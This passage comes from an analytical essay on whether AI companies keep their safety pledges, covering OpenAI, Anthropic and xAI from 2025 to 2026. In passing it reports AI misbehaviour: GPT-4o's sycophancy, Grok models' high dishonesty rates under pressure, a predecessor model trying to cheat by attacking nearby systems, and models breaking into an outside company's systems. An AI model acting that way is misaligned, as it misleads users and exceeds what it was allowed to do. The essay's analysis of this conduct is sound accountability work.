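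Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and tried the model on a small number of users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". The automated test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. Managers had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. They released it because trial users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

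The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's decision resembles the one at Thiokol. In both cases, the people who wanted to go ahead had figures, while those with doubts had only their judgement. Nobody had made it a priority to measure how the rubber behaved in the cold at Thiokol, or sycophancy at OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a tester's unease was just one consideration among others.

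But the comparison fails on the central point of Vaughan's account, the long series of exceptions. OpenAI described one bad launch. Its five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year may have made the company overconfident, but it reported no earlier warnings that it had noticed and explained away. The testers also hadn't identified the fault, whereas Boisjoly predicted which part would fail and why. User approval is also close to a commercial measure, so the incentive view explains the launch about as well.

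OpenAI could also undo its mistake within days, which NASA couldn't. In Perrow's terms, a chatbot's personality is loosely coupled, so it can be reasonable to release an update and see how people react. But releasing a model would be a dangerous way to find out whether it helps people make biological weapons. A company that gets used to correcting mistakes after launch may carry the habit over to mistakes it can't undo.

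OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the user trials look good. Kroll and colleagues recommend this sort of advance agreement. It would have helped the testers in April, provided that managers had treated "slightly off" as a reason to stop.

### Shorter tests

Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes got less than a week, and one tester called this reckless (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Some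 researchers also said that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. This was a weak reply because a policy describes what a company intends to do, and the complaint was about what OpenAI did. Still, shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, since a company can automate much of the work and a small update to a familiar model needs less testing than a new model.

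The drop in testing time from six months to a few days is large enough to suggest drift, but someone may have ordered it to keep up with rivals, which the incentive view would explain better. The culture view would need evidence that testing times shrank from one release to the next, with each safe launch used to justify a shorter test, and the anonymous accounts give only the first and last figures. A former employee's remark to Obsolete that "I could never really tell what we had promised" fits the culture view better, because employees who don't know what their company promised can't notice when its work starts to fall short.

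Companies sometimes have good reason to relax a standard. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in October 2024 after a late round of testing, a critic could have said it was adjusting the rule to suit the practice, but Anthropic made the change publicly and the old interval may have been too short to be useful. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never understood why. A company has good reason to relax a rule if it has found out why a danger is smaller than it thought. If its only reason is that the last few models did no visible harm, it is reasoning as NASA did about the O-rings.

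## Do published pledges change what AI companies do?

The legitimacy view predicts that many companies will publish a pledge and then carry on much as before. The identity view predicts that a pledge will change the work, because employees who take it seriously will build what it requires and object when managers skip it. A pledge has an effect only if the company does something it wouldn't have done otherwise, so checking whether companies kept their word isn't enough to choose between these views. A company may keep a pledge because it was already doing what it promised.

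### Three assessments

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments of 2023, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately judged each company on thirty indicators. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. The vague wording of the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92%. That average includes eight companies that received 100% because they made no models that produce images or sound. The other eight averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, at 17%, and also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

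All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only Google and the start-up Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government test their models for risks.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fit the commitments better. If so, the pledge may explain little of their high scores. The researchers' automated search also covered the period since the start of 2023, so it could include work companies did before they signed.

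In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, examined how much AI companies promise. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

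Frameworks gave especially little detail about who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score for risk governance, which includes risk culture, was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development.

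Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, but didn't assess how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. Some of the scoring was subjective, and AI companies have had far less time to develop their methods than the nuclear industry. The vague wording still matters, because a company that promises to do whatever is "appropriate" can publish its framework and change nothing without clearly breaking the promise. We would expect this kind of document on the legitimacy view, although a company might also write vaguely because it doesn't know which safeguards it will need.

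Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI got failing grades.

The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, and thought Google DeepMind had in effect voided its own. All four had also reversed earlier bans on military use of their models.

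These retreats change what companies promise, but they don't show how closely the companies had followed their earlier promises. The reviewers could compare policy with conduct more directly on whistleblowing. They thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. For example, Meta's policy was reasonable, but Meta was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

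The institute let reviewers decide how much each indicator should count. It had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, so those poor grades don't independently confirm what Stelling and colleagues found.

### What disclosure can hide

All three assessments rely mainly on what companies publish, which can make a company look better or worse than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, but they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

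OpenAI got the highest score on the White House commitments for a period in which its Superalignment team was short of chips. The commitments didn't cover OpenAI's compute pledge, so the shortage didn't lower its score. To find out whether a pledge changed anyone's work, we need evidence from inside the company.

### The safeguards Anthropic built

Anthropic's original policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that passed a stated danger threshold had to meet the next, stricter level. ASL-3 required better protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. The misuse protections were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons.

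To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic credits the policy with this work. It had hoped that making safeguards a condition of launching new models would show its large and growing staff that safeguards were important, and it believes this happened.

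Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial didn't settle the question. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. A company that had adopted its policy only for appearances could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

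In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Anthropic did what it had promised, but it is harder to show that it did so because of the promise. The claim that the promise made the difference comes from Anthropic itself, in the post explaining why it was dropping its pause pledge, and the company had an interest in showing that the old policy had done some good. It also had other reasons to build classifiers. An attack with a biological weapon that Claude had helped make would be a catastrophe for the company as well as for the victims, and Anthropic describes the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable.

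Other companies have built similar defences. By August 2025, xAI was using AI filters to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons (xAI, 2025). Perhaps any sensible company would have built them once its models were good enough at biology. But the other companies may have been copying Anthropic, in which case Anthropic's policy influenced them too.

Anthropic's internal records would be the best evidence of whether it would have built the safeguards without the policy. They might show that a launch plan included no classifiers until someone cited the policy, or that a manager asked to launch without them and was refused. If plans from before September 2023 already included classifiers of the same strength, the policy would deserve much less credit.

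Outsiders could also compare how Anthropic treated different dangers. If it spent heavily on those named in its policy and much less on others that its staff considered equally serious, the policy probably directed the work. Comparing companies is harder because they differ in other ways besides their policies. Mistral, for instance, publishes its model weights and told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them. If they release models as good at biology as Anthropic's were in May 2025, but without similar protection, that would suggest that frameworks matter.

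Seeing whether Anthropic keeps its classifiers after relaxing its policy would be less informative, because keeping a working system takes much less work than building one. Judging by the public evidence, the policy probably had more effect on how soon Anthropic had strong classifiers than on whether it built any.

### xAI's honesty threshold

Sometimes a company stays within its policy by deciding that the policy doesn't cover the case at hand. xAI is a useful example because it published both a numerical limit and its models' scores.

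xAI's August 2025 framework allowed a model to be deployed only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model's neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them.

About a week later, xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that this wasn't a serious concern, because the model was meant for coding and the company didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant.

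This was a poor defence. The threshold had no exception for coding models, and xAI had run the test because customers could also use the model for general chat. Dishonesty matters in coding too, since a model could tell a programmer that it had fixed a bug when it hadn't. Microsoft, which offers the model to its own customers, reported in *Grok Code Fast 1* that the model was less safe than the others it had evaluated and offered in the same way.

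xAI had a better argument available. Its framework allowed for cases in which the benefits of a release outweigh the risks found by one test. But xAI didn't appeal to this clause on the model card. The clause's own example was a release to certain trusted users, whereas xAI was offering the coding model through partners and its service for businesses.

The coding model was not the only one to exceed the limit:

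| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version of the test |

Grok 4 Fast was a general-purpose model, so xAI couldn't excuse its results on the grounds that it was a coding tool. xAI reported in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that adding an instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the non-reasoning mode was still above the limit. In August, xAI had written that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. In the September card, it wrote in one place that it had done this for Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the instructions in use contained nothing explicit about deception.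 The Decoder reported that Grok 4.1 then scored just under the limit.

The Information described the release of the coding model as a breach of xAI's policy, after the watchdog AI Lab Watch pointed it out. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog, accused xAI of trying to violate its policy quietly. The accusation is only partly fair, because xAI itself published the score, though without mentioning the threshold. If xAI had written a vaguer policy or published less, nobody could have shown a breach.

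In December, xAI (2025) kept the limit in a new framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate well below the limit for a single copy of the model. It gave no score for the mode in which several copies work together, because the test interfered with their instructions.

Then in June 2026, xAI (2026) removed the limit. The new framework sets no numerical threshold and lets xAI release a model if it judges the risks acceptable. Grok 4.20 had passed easily two months earlier, so it isn't obvious that xAI removed the limit to let a failing model through. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still included MASK results that August, so the company kept measuring honesty after it stopped promising a particular result.

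Even perfect compliance with xAI's threshold might not have made a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model much less likely. According to the critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, MASK has almost nothing to do with that risk.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute after releasing a coding model in February 2026 that it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, critics argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

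### Which pledges companies follow

Companies seem most likely to follow a pledge when doing so won't delay a product for long, such as a pledge to add a filter to a finished model, label an image or describe what a model can do. Even so, they don't always publish what others expect of them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

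Pledges to give a team more power or resources have a worse record, as OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team shows. A promise to withhold a model after a bad test result is also weak if the company can decide for itself whether the result counts.

The legitimacy view explains the vague frameworks and the weak record on matters that outsiders can't see. It is less able to explain why Anthropic put real work into its classifiers and applied them before it was sure that it had passed the threshold at which its policy required them. The identity view explains this better, and the contrast with xAI, which released a model that was far over the limit, seems to support it.

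But the two companies were dealing with different kinds of pledge. xAI's August framework also required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In April 2026, xAI reported that its filter blocked almost all direct requests of this kind. So xAI seems to have taken its biology limit seriously even though it set aside its honesty limit, perhaps because adding a filter is easier than making a model honest. To show that identity made the difference, we would need a case where two companies made the same promise under similar pressure and only one kept it.

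## Do pledges hold when keeping them is expensive?

When a pledge is easy to keep, outsiders can't tell whether a company kept it out of conviction or self-interest. They can learn more when keeping it means giving up money or time. The identity view predicts such a sacrifice, but the incentive view can explain it only if the company gained something in return. Two cases from 2026 offer a test of these views. Anthropic kept two limits on military use although the US government threatened to blacklist it, and OpenAI slowed work on its most capable models while Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI's.

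### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). The military then used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

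In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He said the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and force the company to drop its limits under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" and offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

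President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hours after the talks broke down, OpenAI disclosed its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman later conceded that the timing "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI CEO Altman says Pentagon deal was rushed*. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced a court challenge, apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute, and offered to keep supplying Claude to the military at a nominal price during the changeover.

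The government had used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk, so the company sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and struck down one designation in August, ruling that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't suggest a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It found that this law covers the risk of anyone manipulating a product, so the government didn't have to show malice (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

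Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it.

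### What the refusal cost and what it bought

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth about 2% of its annual revenue ($9 billion at the end of 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The label was a much greater threat. Anthropic's executives said it could cost billions of dollars in lost business and reputational damage (CGTN, 2026). They had a reason to give the judges a high figure, and Amodei had told customers in March that the vast majority of them were unaffected. But in April the appeals court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", though it refused to suspend the label (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

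By a rough calculation, the refusal might still have been good business. Suppose managers thought the label was 50% likely and would cost $4 billion. Including the lost contract, they would have expected refusing to cost $2.2 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion in late November, so a rise of less than 0.2% in its value would have made up for the loss. The refusal could plausibly have added that much by attracting recruits, reassuring customers who worry about surveillance, and keeping employees who would have left if Anthropic had given in. It also meant the company would not be blamed if Claude, which Amodei considered too unreliable for the task, chose the wrong target.

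The company's managers couldn't know in February how valuable it would become, or that the damage would be limited. Trump's order covered every federal agency, and the Pentagon had threatened to force the company to remove the safeguards anyway. A cautious company that cared only about profit would probably have looked for a compromise. OpenAI seems to have found one, since Altman said that its agreement prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA wouldn't use OpenAI's tools.

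This is fairly close to the comparison that would best separate the two views, but OpenAI hadn't made the same promise as Anthropic, and it announced its deal after Anthropic's talks had failed. The comparison suggests that the two companies wanted different things from the Pentagon. It can't show how much of the difference came from identity.

In his statement, Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He applied the logic of appropriateness to mass domestic surveillance, calling it "incompatible with democratic values" and arguing that where it is legal, this is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. His argument about autonomous weapons was mostly about results. He wrote that today's models aren't reliable enough, but that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Anthropic could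 therefore drop its weapons limit later without contradicting the statement, but dropping the surveillance limit would be much harder to explain.

Anthropic also kept both limits for nine months after the government punished it, including the weeks before its stock market debut on 19 November, when new investors might have welcomed a settlement. The day after the debut, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic's persistence is some evidence for the identity view, although a self-interested company would also want to avoid the humiliation of retreating after months of lawsuits.

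The legitimacy view predicts that a company will give way to a government it depends on. But Anthropic got little of its revenue from the Pentagon, and other people whose opinion mattered to it, including its own staff, expected it to refuse. The culture view explains little about a public ultimatum, because pledges drift when nobody is looking closely at them, and Hegseth's deadline made everyone look at the exact words.

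Amodei's two exceptions were specific enough to tell whether Anthropic had kept to them. Accepting "any lawful use" would have meant giving up both, and the Pentagon would have had good reason to announce it. People could still disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance. Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader restrictions than the two Amodei described.

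The two courts disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic. If Lin is right, the government was partly punishing the company for its public criticism, and Anthropic might have lost less by refusing more quietly. The appeals court found instead that the Pentagon had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. If the appeals court is right, the whole loss came from keeping the limits. Expense alone can't explain which pledges Anthropic keeps, since it removed its pause pledge in the same week.

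### OpenAI slows Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards, even during development, for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

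On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. The previous month, it had disclosed that other OpenAI models had broken into an outside company's systems during testing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that it had not yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but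 gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Altman presented OpenAI's decision to slow AI training as keeping the company's word. He wrote that "we always said we would take action" if models' abilities were outstripping safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

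The large run resumed on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and described how the company had prepared it for release. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI judged the risk low enough for release but at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It warned other users that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

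In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the danger of unauthorised behaviour.

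OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in the following days the company published a document that mentioned the earlier delays, and told Axios that new safety requirements could slow future releases. *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing until 2027 and gave safety as the reason. Safety may not have been the only reason, since ETV Bharat had reported a possible 2027 listing before OpenAI announced the training pause.

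### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

Just before OpenAI announced the training pause, the Financial Times reported that in July the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI had reportedly moved senior members into other teams, which would handle risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the change as part of a wider restructuring.

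OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as a team. OpenAI reached its decision on Astra in August, after the reported change, so someone was still assessing models.

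Specialists spread across a company can do good work, and may have more influence when they sit beside the people building a model. But a central team has a leader who can object on behalf of the whole framework. Several senior safety staff had also recently left, including Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke. Reorganisations weakened the ethics staff whom Sanna Ali and colleagues studied. If the same happened at OpenAI, staff could gradually stop applying the framework's requirements in their daily work, even if its text stayed the same, as the culture view would predict. The Astra delays are evidence against this so far.

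### Why OpenAI slowed down

Only part of the slowdown came from OpenAI's published framework. The framework led to the stricter rules of 7 August, but OpenAI's September account links the two-week training pause to the security incident and the need to strengthen its systems. OpenAI might have paused some training even without the framework, as many companies would after an embarrassing failure.

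Delaying a model release was expensive for OpenAI. ETV Bharat, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company's annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, with much of the increase coming in the five weeks after it released GPT-5.6. Any delay to the next model postponed the next such increase, while Anthropic was growing faster.

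But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Ignoring the rule on Critical models could have exposed the company to legal action under California's SB 53. Investors don't seem to have minded the delays. A share buyback valued OpenAI at $852 billion shortly before it announced the pause, and new investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November.

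The incentive view therefore explains the August slowdown quite well. It also predicts that companies will rewrite their pledges as their models approach the thresholds, and on the day it disclosed the pause, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company says it needs a broader approach now that models are reaching levels that were hypothetical in 2023. This may well be true, but the incentive view will look stronger if the new version has weaker requirements for Critical models than the old one.

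There are also some signs that identity played a part. Besides Altman's appeal to the company's past promises, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). But both men were publicly defending a decision their company had already made, so their statements are weak evidence of how it was made.

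Anthropic's conduct that month is hard to explain on the identity view. A few days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic stated that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If a company's image of itself as careful were enough to make it pause, Anthropic should have paused first. A defender of the view could reply that Anthropic had less need to pause because its safeguards were already better, but outsiders had no good way to check this.

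OpenAI's promise was also much less specific than Anthropic's limits. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it doesn't specify how long any pause must last or who outside the company must agree. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that even for "High" models, one level down, it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Altman's version was vaguer, since it depended on what the company "felt". OpenAI could have continued training with weaker safeguards and called them sufficient.

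That makes the slowdown more impressive in one respect, because OpenAI did more than the wording required. It also applied the stricter rules before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. The September delay is even better evidence, because Jain's "bar" wasn't a published number. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with little risk that outsiders would accuse it of breaking a promise. The delay did bring OpenAI some credit, though, because the news came out the day before technology executives were due to meet Trump.

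| | Anthropic's military limits | OpenAI's Astra slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs | A $200 million contract and exclusion from Pentagon work | Weeks of delayed training, later releases and extra computing power |
| Likely benefits | Recruits, loyal staff and customers' trust | Loyal staff, less legal exposure and fewer accidents |
| Specific enough to break? | Yes | Only in part |
| Incentive view | Expected a compromise unless reputation was worth more | Expected a short pause and a rewritten policy |
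| Identity view | Expected a refusal | Expected a pause if staff saw caution as central to OpenAI |
| Legitimacy view | Gave no clear prediction | Expected a well-publicised response |
| Culture view | Had little to say | Expected OpenAI to explain the warnings away, which it didn't |

The Pentagon dispute supports the identity view more strongly than the Astra slowdown does, because Anthropic had made an explicit promise and faced an explicit threat before it decided. Safety, law and self-interest all gave OpenAI reason to slow down for a while, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

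### Pledges that companies break quietly

Both companies kept their word, but these two cases don't show that AI companies usually do so when it is expensive. Companies have a strong incentive to announce their sacrifices and keep quiet about the pledges they break.

Suppose AI companies face 20 expensive decisions and keep their pledges in ten of them. They announce eight of the ten kept pledges, and journalists discover three of the ten broken ones. The public then knows of 11 cases, and the companies kept their word in eight of them, or 73%, although the true figure is 50%. The shortfall in OpenAI's compute pledge could easily have gone undiscovered if people who knew the team's work hadn't talked to a reporter.

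Some bias runs the other way. A manager who cancels a risky experiment because of a safety framework is unlikely to publicise the decision. Companies also avoid making the promises they would find hardest to keep, so those promises are never counted.

This problem affects the Pentagon dispute less than the Astra slowdown, because the public would almost certainly have heard about the dispute whichever way Anthropic decided. OpenAI chose to reveal its doubts about Astra. If it had ignored them, outsiders might not have learned of them until the model's release, if at all.

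Researchers could reduce the bias by starting from the thresholds in a company's framework and checking what the company did each time a model approached or crossed one. For OpenAI, the cases would include June 2025, when it described new safeguards as its models approached the "High" level in biology, and the disputed release of its coding model in February 2026. Astra would then be one of several cases, and the record would be mixed.

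## Did Anthropic break with its identity when it dropped its pause pledge?

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use but dropped its pledge to pause. The pledge is the better test of whether identity binds a company, because Anthropic made it voluntarily and for more than two years it was the clearest sign that the company meant to be more careful than its rivals. Anthropic should have kept the pledge if identity can hold a company to a particular promise. If identity only gives leaders reasons for their decisions, Anthropic's leaders should have been able to drop the pledge and explain that a careful company would do the same.

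### The policy from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe. It expected its next requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that the catastrophic risk posed by other companies' models would not justify its own models posing one. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for such policies, described the company as adopting its own unilaterally, and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

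Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk, which is close to the excuse it had ruled out a year earlier. It no longer had to consult the government first, but it had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 2.2 kept this clause in a footnote to a paragraph about how Anthropic changes the policy. The summary at the front still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

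Anthropic also relaxed some narrower promises shortly before it would have had to keep them. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before training a model that needed the third. When it released such a model in May 2025, it had described the abilities that would call for the fourth level but had not published the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect that month, no longer required the third level's security to protect against theft by well-placed employees. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk, but the change loosened the requirement just before Anthropic would have had to meet it.

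The main changes were these:

| | September 2023 (1.0) | May 2025 (2.2) | February 2026 (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training, delay release or both | Use interim measures or withdraw the model; pause training until security is ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| A rival is careless | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards, but must admit the danger and press for regulation | No promise to delay |
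| Theft of models by states | Must be expensive for them | Strong protection required for the most capable models | Strong protection recommended to the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Test results where possible | Summaries when a model comes out | A Risk Report every three to six months |

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promises, for example, to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It will argue for the industry-wide recommendations and try to set an example, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

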